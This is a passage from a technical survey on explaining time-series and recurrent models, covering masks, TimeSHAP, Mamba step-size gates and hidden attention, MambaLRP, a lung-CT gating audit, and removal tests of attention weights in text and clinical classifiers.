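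The result also depends on the replacement value. If that value is the average of the two steps, masking both still leaves an input of (1, 1), so the smallest mask is empty.

The deletion variant has to select both steps, because replacing only one has no effect. Running both variants therefore helps detect redundant evidence. If a set of steps is enough to preserve the prediction but removing it barely changes the output, the input must contain the same evidence elsewhere.

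*Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, July 2026) compares three methods that each explain a Transformer's prediction for one series from Epilepsy, a real-world dataset in the UCR archive, by selecting half of the time steps. The half chosen by TimeX was enough to preserve the prediction, but removing it lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001. Removing the half chosen by TimeX++ lowered it by 0.514, and removing the half chosen by TimePNS, the paper's own method, lowered it by 0.740.

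TimePNS aims for masks that are both sufficient and necessary. For a set of inputs M, the quantity of interest is the probability that

- the prediction stays the same when only M is kept, and
- the prediction changes when M is replaced.

In the two-step example, neither step meets both conditions alone, but the two together do.

Maximising this probability directly would take too much computation, so TimePNS approximates it. It first learns a sufficient mask and a model that describes the series through a smaller set of underlying factors. It then changes one factor at one time step, carries the effect forward to later steps, rebuilds the series and measures how far the classifier's confidence drops. These drops are the training targets for a gate that refines the mask.

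Changing one factor at a time can miss redundancy in a different way. In the two-step example, changing either step alone has no effect, so both steps would look unnecessary unless the learned model carried the change from step 1 to step 2.

On FreqShapes, TimePNS had an AUPRC of 0.857, compared with 0.829 for the 2024 version of TimeX++ in the same paper. Ma and colleagues do not compare TimePNS with the 2026 version, which scored 0.891 in its own paper, so it is unclear which of the two is better.

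### Masks compared with TimeSHAP

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) computes a Shapley value for each time step in a recurrent model's input. It switches a step off by replacing all its variables with their averages in the training data, and estimates how much the step adds to the score across combinations of the other steps. In the two-step example, whichever step is switched on first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. These values correctly treat the steps as equal but don't show that either alone would have been enough.

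The paper applies the method to a GRU that detects when a fraudster has taken over a bank account. In one sequence of 286 events, the model gave a fraud score of 0.84. The event four places before the last, a change to the account settings, contributed 0.48, and the one just before the last contributed 0.24. The last event, a transaction, contributed only 0.001, so the earlier events had in effect already determined the score. The settings change was followed by a login and a transaction, a pattern that fraud analysts know well.

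Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every combination of steps, and the number of combinations doubles with each added step. The median sequence in the study had about 139 events, so Bento and colleagues sampled 32,000 combinations. They also grouped older events into one block when their total contribution was below 0.025. Grouping cut the median length to 14 and made exact values possible for 58% of sequences. Without grouping, the standard deviation over ten runs was 1.71 times the mean. With grouping, it was still 0.98 times the mean, so a single run can be unreliable for a long sequence.

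| | Dynamask with one value per step | TimeSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Which few steps are enough to preserve the prediction | How much each step adds on average |
| Sign | None | Positive or negative |
| Total | Set by the chosen fraction a | The score minus the score for an average input |
| Access to the model | Gradients | Outputs only |
| Cost per input | About 1,000 forward and backward passes for each a | Up to 32,000 forward passes, plus the grouping |
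| Two equal steps, either enough | 1 and 0, in arbitrary order | 0.5 each |

A mask value of 1 does not mean that a step contributed more than a step with a Shapley value of 0.5. Neither Jang and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues included TimeSHAP in their comparisons, so there is no direct evidence on whether masks or TimeSHAP are more faithful to the same recurrent model.

### When to use a mask

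A mask is a better choice than built-in weights if the model is already in use, since adding a readout or attention layer would create a different model to explain. A mask is also better for questions about inputs, because each trial runs the whole model. The result therefore includes what the hidden state carries from one step to the next, which readout or attention weights leave out. A mask can also be used to answer questions that contributions cannot answer directly, such as which six hours of a patient's record would have led to the same prediction.

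A mask is a poor choice for finding what each hidden state added to the score if the model has a linear readout, because multiplying the readout weights by the activations gives the exact answer with almost no computation. A mask is also a poor choice if the reader needs to know whether a step raised or lowered the score. Integrated gradients and TimeSHAP both show this, and TIMING takes about 0.04 seconds per patient.

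Integrated gradients has matched or beaten Dynamask in most later comparisons, so it makes sense to run it first and fit a mask only if a small sufficient set of time steps is needed. Any report of the mask should then include its replacement value, its size, the error it leaves, and a second fit with a different replacement value to show which of the chosen steps stay the same.

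## Reading gates and step sizes in newer recurrent models

A mask has to be fitted separately, but many newer recurrent models already compute a number resembling a mask value for each token (one item of the sequence, such as a word, a sensor reading or an image patch). In the Mamba model (*Mamba*, 2023), this number is the step size Δ, which sets how strongly the token updates the hidden state. Anyone running the model can read Δ without extra computation.

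### The Mamba update

The hidden state of a Mamba layer consists of many separate numbers, or cells. Each cell follows the rule

h(t) = exp(−λ·Δ(t))·h(t−1) + Δ(t)·B(t)·x(t),

where λ is a positive decay rate that stays the same for every input once training ends. The layer's output is the sum of C(t)·h(t) over its cells. The model computes Δ, B and C afresh from each token. If Δ is close to zero, the exponential is close to 1 and the second term almost vanishes, so the state passes through nearly unchanged. If Δ is large, the old state almost disappears and the new input takes its place. A high Δ therefore looks like a sign that the token matters.

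This rule is close to an older kind of gate. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026) points out that the released Mamba code uses a simplified input term. In the exact version, each step is a weighted average of the old state and the new input, with weights exp(−λ·Δ) and 1 − exp(−λ·Δ). Mamba computes Δ as ln(1 + exp(z)), where z is a linear function of the token. With λ and B both equal to 1, the exact update becomes

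h(t) = (1 − g(t))·h(t−1) + g(t)·x(t), with g = 1/(1 + exp(−z)),

which is a simple gated recurrent network with one gate.

Unlike an LSTM, Mamba uses Δ for both writing and forgetting. Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) call this complementary gating in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*. Hartl and colleagues expected this coupling to make counting difficult, and trained Mamba-2 to handle sequences with equal numbers of two symbols. Its accuracy fell from 100% at the training length of 128 tokens to 24% at 2,048. The coupling also makes Δ ambiguous as an explanation, because a high value can mean that the token has something worth storing or that the old state needs clearing.

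LSTM and GRU gates depend on both the current input and the previous hidden state. Mamba's Δ depends only on the current token's representation, so in the first layer it can reflect only that token and perhaps a few tokens just before it. In later layers, Δ can reflect wider context only through the representations that earlier layers produce. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) notes that Δ depends only on the current token's representation and proposes a version that uses the state instead.

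The first version of Mamba computes a separate Δ for each channel at every token, and a small image model has 384 channels in each layer. The same Δ also has different effects in different cells. With a Δ of 1, a cell with a decay rate of 0.1 keeps 90% of its old state, while a cell with a decay rate of 10 keeps almost none.

### Hidden attention

Δ describes what happens when a token arrives, but what remains of it at the end depends on every later token. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, work this out by unrolling the recurrence. As in the linear models above, the output at step t is a weighted sum of the inputs up to t. In one cell, the weight on input s is

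α(t,s) = C(t) · exp(−λ·(Δ(s+1) + … + Δ(t))) · Δ(s)·B(s).

The last part is what the model wrote at step s, the exponential is the share of it that remains after the later steps, and C(t) determines how the model reads the cell at step t. Ali and colleagues call these weights hidden attention. Unlike ordinary attention weights, they do not pass through a softmax, so they can be negative and need not sum to one.

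The table shows a worked example with three tokens in a single cell, using the exact version of the update with λ, B and C all equal to 1.

| Token | Δ | Old state kept | Weight when written | Weight in the final output | Input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −1 | −0.50 |

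The contributions add up to 0.47, matching the step-by-step recurrence (1.6, then 1.94, then 0.47). Token 1 has by far the highest Δ, but token 3 has a higher weight in the output because no later step decays it. If token 3 had a Δ of 2.30, the update would keep only a tenth of the old state, and the weight on token 1 would fall from 0.36 to 0.07 with no change in token 1's own Δ.

The ranking also depends on the input term. The released code multiplies the input by Δ itself, so the three weights become 0.72, 0.05 and 0.69, and token 1 moves ahead of token 3.

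These weights hold the gates fixed, so they can leave out much of a token's effect on the output. In the example, the output would have been 1.94 if token 3 had a Δ of zero, which would have left the state unchanged. Token 3 therefore lowered the output by 1.47. Its hidden attention contribution is only −0.50, and the other −0.97 comes from erasing some of what the first two tokens had stored. This erasure appears in the table only as smaller weights for tokens 1 and 2.

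A real model has one such set of weights for every channel in every layer. Ali and colleagues average them over channels, which lets positive and negative weights cancel. They then add an identity matrix to each layer's averaged matrix, to represent the connection that carries tokens past the layer, and multiply the resulting matrices together, a method called rollout. A second method uses gradients to produce a map for a particular class. In an image classifier, they found that the patches nearest the token used for classification had the most influence on average over the test set. One would expect this pattern when each token in between shrinks the weights of the tokens before it.

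### Adding the rest of the block

Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, and an activation function called SiLU reshapes the result. A hidden-attention weight on position 7 may therefore apply to a blend of tokens 4 to 7 rather than to token 7 alone. After the recurrence, the model multiplies the output by a second branch computed from the same token.

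Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write each of these parts as a matrix and multiply them:

H = gate branch × hidden attention × activation × convolution.

For Mamba-2, the formulation adds a matrix for the normalisation that follows the gate branch. SiLU fits because SiLU(x) is x times a number between 0 and 1, which one can treat as a fixed weight for a given input. The formulation leaves out constants. It also covers other recurrent designs such as RWKV and Griffin.

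The same removal test evaluates both sets of explanations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test masks between 10% and 90% of the pixels and averages the classifier's percentage accuracy. Masking the most relevant pixels first should make accuracy low, and masking the least relevant first should keep it high.

| Explanation | Most relevant first: hidden attention | Most relevant first: unified | Least relevant first: hidden attention | Least relevant first: unified |
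|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over layers | 17.3 | 13.3 | 34.0 | 47.7 |
| Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 41.9 | 50.0 |
| With gradients | 16.6 | 11.4 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

The unified version does better in every comparison, and both versions explain the same model, so the extra parts matter. Wolf and colleagues also removed the parts one at a time and measured how well the maps overlapped with the outlines of the pictured objects. The full version scored 62.5%, compared with 50.6% without the convolution, 55.8% without the gate branch and 62.4% without the activation. Overlap with object outlines is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness, but removing the convolution lowered the score most, and explanations of Mamba rarely mention it.

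Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, compute a vector for each pair of tokens that represents the part of output i that came from token j. The score is the vector's length, so it has no sign. SiLU makes this split inexact. If two tokens each add 1 to its input, SiLU(2) is 1.76, but applying SiLU to each token separately gives 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso accept this error. Treating SiLU's multiplier as fixed, as Wolf and colleagues do, gives each token 0.88 and recovers the full 1.76, but ignores that each token also changes the multiplier. Pitorro and Treviso also trained a version of Mamba-2 without the activation, which makes their split exact, and its translations scored almost the same (83.3 against 83.4 on a standard quality measure).

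One test of LaTIM used small models trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens. Each copied token has to come from its original, so the right answer is nearly certain. On Mamba-2, the ranking score (an AUC, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.98 for LaTIM and 0.79 for hidden attention. On the first version of Mamba, the scores were much closer, at 0.88 for LaTIM and 0.84 for hidden attention.

### MambaLRP

Hidden attention and its successors compute weights in the forward pass. *MambaLRP* adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and is meant to keep total relevance the same from layer to layer. Gradient times input fails to conserve this total in three places, and MambaLRP corrects each one.

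- **SiLU.** It treats the multiplier as a constant, as in the unified formulation.
- **The recurrence.** It treats the quantities computed from Δ, B and C as constants, as hidden attention does.
- **The gate branch.** It halves the relevance, because both factors of the product depend on the token and each would otherwise receive the full amount. For x·x at x = 3, for example, the output is 9, but gradient times input gives 6 × 3 = 18.

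This takes one forward and one backward pass. The paper measures faithfulness as the gap between the curve from removing the least relevant parts first and the curve from removing the most relevant first. On ImageNet, MambaLRP scored 4.7, compared with 2.7 for hidden attention with gradients, 1.2 for integrated gradients, and about zero for both gradient times input and random order. Leaving out the rule for the recurrence cut the score from 4.7 to 0.1, while leaving out either of the other rules lowered it by at most 0.7. Giving the gates no credit of their own was therefore essential, much as it was for the LSTM rules of Arras and colleagues.

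These results do not show that MambaLRP is the best method in general. The comparison used the original hidden attention, which leaves out the convolution and gate branch. In Pitorro and Treviso's copying test on the first version of Mamba, MambaLRP's AUC was 0.40, below chance, though it had to combine all layers, while the other maps came from the one layer where copying happened. For translation, they compared each map with the correct word pairings. In all six comparisons, MambaLRP beat the LaTIM variant that combines all layers. The best single layer of LaTIM did better than MambaLRP, but a user could not identify that layer without the correct pairings.

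### An audit of the step size

All these methods treat the step size Δ as one factor among several. A stronger claim is that a token with a step size of zero cannot affect the prediction. In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) built a model based on this claim, found the claim partly right, and published an audit in November 2026.

Parveen and Zia's model takes image patches as input instead of time steps. It cuts a small crop of a CT scan around a lung nodule into 64 patches, which a single Mamba block processes in both directions. The model uses the block's output to predict six features that radiologists rate, such as texture and spiculation (a spiky edge), and computes the probability of cancer from those six predictions alone. A learned gate gives each patch a number between 0 and 1. About two-thirds of the patches get exactly 0, and Parveen and Zia call these patches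 closed.

A patch can reach the block's output by five paths, and the gate multiplies all of them:

- the input to the convolution, which mixes a patch into the three that follow it;
- the step size, which controls the update of the state;
- a shortcut from the convolution's output past the state;
- the branch that multiplies the output of the recurrence;
- a copy of the patch that bypasses the whole block.

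Parveen and Zia trained 15 models, using three random seeds for each of five splits of 764 nodules. They then held the gates fixed, replaced the closed patches with air or extreme noise, and measured how much the six feature scores and the cancer score changed. They repeated this with different paths left ungated.

| What the gate closes | Largest change in the cancer score | Runs with no change at all |
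|---|---|---|
| All five paths | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| All except the step size | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Only the convolution input | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| All except the convolution input | 5.02 | 0 of 15 |
| Only the convolution input, with closed patches left in the final pooling | 4.14 | 0 of 15 |
| Nothing | 5.40 | 0 of 15 |

Closing the step size Δ was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to keep a patch's content out of the state. The convolution had already copied that content into the patch's neighbours, whose own step sizes then let it into the state. If the convolution instead receives a zero for the patch, none of the patch's content can enter the state, even with Δ open. The state still fades a little at the patch's position, but by an amount that does not depend on what the patch contained.

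The other requirement is that closed patches have no weight in the final pooling, where the model averages its outputs over patches. Otherwise, the gate must also close the multiplying branch, which still carries the closed patches' content.

The claim fits an ordinary Mamba model even less well. The model's formula for Δ can give small values but never exactly zero, so every token also has some influence through the state.

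### Ranking patches by the gate

A guarantee about closed patches leaves open how well the gate ranks the rest. Parveen and Zia replaced patches with air in ranked order and measured how quickly the cancer score moved, on a scale where higher is better. The averages over the 15 models were:

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.655 |
| The model's own gate | 0.905 |
| MambaLRP | 0.927 |
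| Gradient times input | 0.927 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.937 |

The gate was far better than chance, but it beat MambaLRP in only three of the 15 models and hidden attention in none. The test may favour methods that use gradients, since it measures changes in the same score they differentiate. When the researchers instead retrained a classifier without the top-ranked patches, the gate and hidden attention did not differ significantly. MambaLRP had no advantage over gradient times input here, possibly because a single block has little of the gradient noise MambaLRP was designed to correct.

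The ranking came from the added gate, not from Δ as an ordinary Mamba model computes it. So the audit is direct evidence that closing Δ does not exclude a token, but only indirect evidence about heat maps of Δ.

### Gate maps from shuffled labels

Parveen and Zia next shuffled the training labels, so that neither the six features nor the diagnosis had any real connection to the images. The retrained model could no longer predict cancer (its AUC was 0.48). If the gate showed the evidence for the diagnosis, the retrained model's gate maps should have differed from the original model's, but the rank correlation between them was 0.993, about the same as the 0.992 between two models trained on real labels with different seeds.

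The training explains this. For half of the patients, the researchers also gave the model an outline of the nodule and penalised the gate for closing patches inside it. They kept these outlines when they shuffled the labels. The gate had learned to find nodules, and it could do so without learning anything about which ones were malignant.

The model also has a separate gate for each of the six features, and these did little better. Their maps correlated about as strongly with those of the shuffled-label model (0.753) as they did between ordinary runs (0.750). After the researchers subtracted the part that all six maps shared, the remainder correlated at only 0.078 between ordinary runs, so a map for "texture" had almost no stable pattern of its own. The remainder's correlation with the shuffled-label model was 0.034, and it was the lower of the two in all five splits, which suggests that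 the labels had a slight effect.

This test used one seed, and its result depends on the outlines. It does not show that a gate trained only on diagnoses would also ignore them. An earlier version trained without outlines had a lower AUC (0.80 instead of 0.84), and its gates placed less than half as much of their weight on the nodule.

### What a guarantee about ignored tokens explains

For a given pattern of gates, the guarantee rules out any explanation that relies on the content of a closed patch. If a patch containing a hospital's watermark is closed, for example, the prediction cannot depend on what the watermark looks like, and anyone can check this by corrupting the patch. A low value there on a heat map would not rule out that dependence.

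The guarantee does not cover the choice of gates. A patch's content determines whether the gate closes it, so changing a closed patch can open it. In the earlier version of the model, replacing closed patches with air and recomputing the gates reopened all of them, and the feature scores moved by 0.445 on average.

The guarantee also doesn't explain why the model predicts cancer. About 20 patches remain open, and the guarantee doesn't distinguish those that raised the score from those that lowered it or had no effect. Parveen and Zia suggest using the gate to determine which patches could matter and a method such as hidden attention to rank those patches.

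The study uses one public dataset, one slice per nodule and mainly one-block models, whereas most time-series models have several blocks. The algebra behind the guarantee should carry over to time steps, since it does not depend on what the tokens represent. With stacked blocks, however, the gate must also close the multiplying branch and the bypassing copy, or the token can still affect the output through a later block. With two untrained blocks, leaving the bypass open changed the output by as much as 225, while the gate on Δ remained unnecessary. The guarantee held in all 15 runs of a trained two-block model with all paths gated. The ranking and shuffled-label results are less likely to transfer, because they depend on this task and on the outlines. Parveen and Zia expect a similar analysis to hold for Mamba-2 but have not run it.

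### Relevance reaches the gates late

Δ might still be higher for tokens that matter, even though nothing guarantees it. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, October 2026) tested this on two Mamba-2 language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models saw a name, then a phone book, and had to give that person's number. Because the name came first, a well-adjusted gate could have let in the right number and kept out the rest.

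Both models did worse as the phone book grew. Putting a flag word directly before the right entry helped greatly, and more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. The model could already have worked out from the name whatever the flag added, so it must have had trouble recognising the entry as relevant while reading it.

To see where this recognition happens, Yarden and colleagues trained linear classifiers at every layer to tell the right entry from the others. With the flag, the classifiers could easily read relevance from a token's representation within one or two layers, but without it, this took nearly ten. A classifier that saw only the gate values took longer, improving gradually over roughly another ten layers from about the point where relevance first appeared in the representation.

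The gates nevertheless strongly influenced the answer. When the researchers copied the gate values for the number's ten digits from the flagged run into the unflagged one, accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. Copying in the other direction lowered it to the unflagged level. Multiplying the same gates by a large enough factor made retrieval nearly perfect, and shrinking them nearly eliminated it. This is compatible with the audit of the lung model, because Δ can control how much of a token the state retains even though it cannot exclude the token entirely.

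When the researchers copied the gates layer by layer, most of the improvement came from the early and middle layers. These included layers where the representation already encoded relevance but the gates did not yet reflect it. In those layers, a heat map of Δ can look the same for the right entry and the wrong ones, even though the Δ values there strongly affect whether the model stores the number. In a later layer, the map may show the right entry clearly, but only after the layers that needed to store it have failed to do so.

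A map of Δ from one layer therefore cannot show whether the model as a whole used a token. Δ can be small in an early layer for a token that the model goes on to use, and large in a late layer for a token whose content was never properly stored. Interpreting the gates requires looking at all the layers and then changing the token's gate values, as Yarden and colleagues did, to see whether the answer changes.

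## Testing the weights by removing time steps

Yarden and colleagues checked gates by changing them and observing how the answer changed. A removal test applies the same idea to any set of time-step weights.

### The procedure

1. Run the model on sequences it did not see in training. For each one, note the predicted class and its probability.
2. Rank the time steps by their weights. If the scores have signs, put the steps that most support the predicted class first.
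3. Before looking at any results, decide how many steps to remove (k) and what to put in their place.
4. Remove the top k steps and record the new probability of the same class.
5. Put them back, remove k random steps instead, and repeat with many random draws.
6. Do the same with the bottom k steps.
7. Keep only the top k steps and remove all the others.
8. Average each result over the sequences, and repeat for several values of k.

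The random draws show how much damage any removal does. If the top steps are next to each other, the random sets should also be unbroken runs, because a model can often make up for one missing hour from its neighbours but not for five in a row. Removing the bottom steps is a weaker check because the lowest attention weights in a long sequence are often close to zero, and deleting those steps changes almost nothing even if the top of the ranking is wrong.

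The test follows the predicted class, not the correct one, because an explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top steps are missing. Sufficiency is the fall when only the top steps remain. Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.90. Without the top steps the probability is 0.35, and with only the top steps it is 0.80. Then

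comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55
sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means that the steps are enough. Both scores need to be compared with the random control. If removing random steps lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, removing the top-ranked steps lowers it by only 0.25 more.

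Some studies combine comprehensiveness and sufficiency into one score. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, which gives 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495 in the example. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) subtracts sufficiency from comprehensiveness, which gives 0.45. Selecting more steps can easily inflate a combined score. When Zheng and colleagues removed the limit on how much their forecasting model could select, it selected everything and scored a perfect 1.0, although an explanation that excludes nothing is useless. Scores are therefore comparable only at the same k.

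A low score does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful, either. The same study tested DLinear, a forecasting model where each input's contribution can be calculated exactly from the linear weights. These contributions scored only 0.39, 0.52 and 0.84 on three datasets, because DLinear relies on the whole input window rather than on a small set of inputs. DLinear is not recurrent, but NeuroView-RNN's readout is also linear. If its output is a sum of many small contributions, removing the top few will barely change it, even if the ranking is accurate.

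### Zeroing an input, a hidden state or a weight

"Removing a step" can mean several operations. The toy model with readings 4, 0 and 2 has hidden states 4, 2 and 3, so an average readout gives a score of 3. The table shows the score after removing step 2 in each of four ways.

| Set to zero | Calculation | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | (4 + 2 + 3) / 3 | 3.00 | 0 |
| The hidden state, in the readout only | (4 + 0 + 3) / 3 | 2.33 | −0.67 |
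| The hidden state, in the recurrence as well | (4 + 0 + 2) / 3 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| The weight, with the others rescaled to sum to one | (4 + 3) / 2 | 3.50 | +0.50 |

Zeroing the input has no effect because it was already zero. Hiding the state from the readout removes its direct contribution, and resetting it in the recurrence also stops it from reaching step 3. Zeroing the weight and rescaling the others raises the score because the dropped state was below the average.

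Only the first operation tests a claim about inputs. The second and fourth test how the readout uses the hidden states, which is all that readout weights and attention weights describe. In a readout with separate weights for each class, zeroing every class's weights at a step is the same as hiding that step's state from the readout. Zeroing only one class's weights can change the highest-scoring class just because that class loses the step's contribution while the others keep theirs.

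### NeuroView-RNN's test on Chinatown

Barberan and colleagues ran a removal test on Chinatown, the dataset of 24 hourly pedestrian counts. They ranked the hours by the mean weights of one NeuroView GRU, set the top ones to zero and measured accuracy.

| Hours removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% |
| 1 | 72.7% |
| 5 | 43.87% |
| 10 | 89.5% |

The first two drops in accuracy look like good evidence for the weights, but accuracy then recovers. Barberan and colleagues explain that each class has only about five hours with large positive weights. Removing ten also removes hours with negative weights, which affects the decision in the opposite direction.

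That is plausible, but it undermines the first half of the result. The top ten hours include the top five. With the top ten removed, the remaining 14 hours were enough for 89.5% accuracy. With only the top five removed, the model had those 14 hours and five more, yet it was wrong more than half the time. A lack of information cannot explain this. More likely, the removal biased the model's predictions towards one class.

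Accuracy is a poor measure here because it can't distinguish a shift in predictions toward one class from a loss of information. Predictions unrelated to the input could score anywhere from 27.5%, if the model always chose the smaller class, to 72.5%, if it always chose the larger. The 72.7% accuracy after removing one hour is within one sequence of the larger class's share, so the model appears to have put nearly every sequence in that class.

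The match may still be a coincidence. Neither 96.4% nor 43.87% corresponds to a whole number of the 345 test sequences, so the figures may be averages over batches or over the two classes. If they are averages over the classes, always predicting the larger class would score 50%, and 72.7% would mean something else. The paper does not report how many sequences the model assigned to each class, which would settle the question.

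The test also has no random control, although one would have taken little compute. Barberan and colleagues could have zeroed each of the 24 hours in turn and sampled from the 42,504 possible sets of five hours. Without these runs, we can't tell whether zeroing any other hour would also have lowered accuracy to about 72%.

The paper is also inconsistent about what was zeroed. The text describes setting time steps to zero, the table's caption describes removing the top weights for each class, and the appendix describes zeroing input data in one sentence and weights in another. If the inputs were zeroed, a zero would mean an empty street, or an average hour if the counts were standardised, rather than missing data.

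Barberan and colleagues also removed the hours with the most negative weights for one class. Accuracy on that class stayed the same at first and rose once they had removed ten hours. The same rise would occur if removing hours simply shifted the model's predictions towards that class, which would lower accuracy on the other class.

### Attention weights in text classifiers

Serrano and Smith ran a much more careful test in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019). They trained classifiers to sort Yahoo Answers questions by topic and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating, with five or ten classes in each task. The main models processed the text with bidirectional GRUs and then applied attention. Some were hierarchical, with one layer of attention over the words of each sentence and a final layer over the sentences. Others were flat, with a single layer over all the words.

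Serrano and Smith zeroed weights only in the final attention layer, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the classification layer again. They rescaled because the weighted sum would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never happens in training.

The first test removed a single weight, either the highest or another chosen at random. The table shows how often this changed the predicted class for the hierarchical recurrent models.

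| Dataset | Highest weight removed | Random weight removed |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Removing the highest weight changed the prediction two to five times as often as removing a random one, so the weights carry some information about importance. But in 84 to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the prediction. The average text had between four and 16 sentences, so the top sentence usually wasn't needed even in a short text. Redundant evidence may explain part of this, since several sentences in a question about sport can each reveal the topic.

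The second test removed weights in ranked order, highest first, until the prediction changed. The fewer removals needed, the better the ranking identifies what the decision depends on. Serrano and Smith compared ranking by attention with a random order, with ranking by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, and with ranking by that gradient multiplied by the weight. Attention often did better than the random order but clearly worse than both gradient orders. In each of the 16 models that read the text with a recurrent or convolutional network, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention needed fewer than the gradient order.

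In the flat recurrent models, whatever the removal order, the prediction often changed only after a large share of the words, sometimes nearly all, had been removed. It changed much sooner when a convolutional network that sees only two words on either side replaced the GRU. It changed sooner still in models with neither network, where attention applied directly to the word vectors and ranked them about as well as gradients did. Serrano and Smith conclude that the recurrent network spreads the evidence from a few words over many hidden states. This fits Tutek and Šnajder's later finding that one hidden state often gives nearly the same answer as the whole sentence.

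Serrano and Smith deliberately used a lenient standard. They asked only whether the weights show which hidden states the classifier needs, so even a perfect result would not have shown which words mattered.

### Clinical models in 2026

Recent removal tests of attention mostly use hospital data. In March 2026, Fan and colleagues compared six explanation methods on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They trained three models on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The models were StageNet, which is recurrent, StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet, and a Transformer. The researchers explained about 1,000 samples and included a random ranking as a control.

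The control was useful because not every method outperformed it. Integrated gradients and SHAP did so in all nine combinations of model and task, but LIME and DeepLIFT, two popular methods, each did worse than the control in three of the nine.

The best method overall was gradient-weighted attention, which multiplies the attention weights by their gradients. It applies only to the two models with attention, and it beat the random ranking in all six of their combinations. It beat integrated gradients in four of the six and ran about 15 times faster. That is weak evidence that it ranks time steps better than integrated gradients, since if the two methods were equally good, it would still win at least four of six about a third of the time. Fan and colleagues did not score raw attention weights, so their result supports multiplying the weights by gradients but not reading the usual heat map of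 raw weights.

The paper also suggests adding attention layers to recurrent models to make them easier to interpret, on the grounds that StageAttn predicted about as well as StageNet. This is roughly true for death and length of stay. For ketoacidosis, the F1 score fell from 0.17 with StageNet to 0.06 with StageAttn, although another measure barely changed.

In November 2026, Yeo and colleagues included attention among the explanation methods they scored. For each method, they removed the top-ranked measurements from intensive-care records and summarised comprehensiveness over several amounts of removal. The table gives the results for the four models with attention scores, averaged over three tasks and two datasets. Higher values are better.

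| Ranking | HyMaTE | Discrete | Discrete, pretrained | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.067 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

HyMaTE combines Mamba layers with a Transformer and is the only one of the four models with a recurrent part. It is also the only one where attention did better than integrated gradients, though the margin was too small to matter. Attention did much better than random on all four models, but much worse than integrated gradients on the last two.

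The order also depends on the task. For predicting death with the discrete Transformer, attention scored 0.100 on the older dataset and integrated gradients scored 0.086. When Yeo and colleagues applied the same model to newer patients without retraining it, the score for attention barely changed (0.097), while the score for integrated gradients fell to 0.045. All these scores come from ranking single measurements, such as one blood pressure reading, so they don't directly show how well attention ranks whole time steps.

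A third test, from October 2026, zeroes the weights on variables rather than time steps. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, forecast the next value of each variable in irregular medical records. Their model keeps only each variable's latest value, its recent slope and the time since it was measured, and uses attention to weight the variables for each forecast. On a dataset with 37 variables, zeroing the three highest weights for each forecast and rescaling the rest raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, to about 19 times its original level. Zeroing the three lowest weights changed the error by about 0.00001.

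Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful, but their comparison was very likely to give this result. Deleting weights close to zero has no effect, and the study had no random control. It also measured the error against the true values instead of the change in the forecast. The two usually change together, but a removal can change a forecast greatly without changing its error.

### When the altered input is unlike the training data

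In the CVTA test, the error for oxygen saturation rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996, a factor of about 130. The model adds each variable's latest value directly to its forecast, outside the attention, so it could still have repeated that value after losing the information from attention. Such a large error suggests that the rescaled weights produced a badly wrong correction to that value, because that combination of weights never occurred in training. If so, much of the rise reflects how fragile the model is rather than how much it relied on the deleted variables.

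Arras and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a task where they knew which steps mattered. They trained LSTMs to subtract one number from another, with both numbers at random places in a longer sequence. Occlusion, which zeroes one step at a time, assigned only 25% of the credit to the two steps that held the numbers. Spreading credit evenly would have given those steps about 15%, so occlusion did little better. Arras and colleagues suggest that the network "gets confused" because every training sequence had contained two relevant numbers.

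Removal tests also zero out time steps. On these LSTMs, zeroing irrelevant steps changed the output a good deal, so an explanation could have scored poorly on a removal test even if it identified exactly the right two steps.

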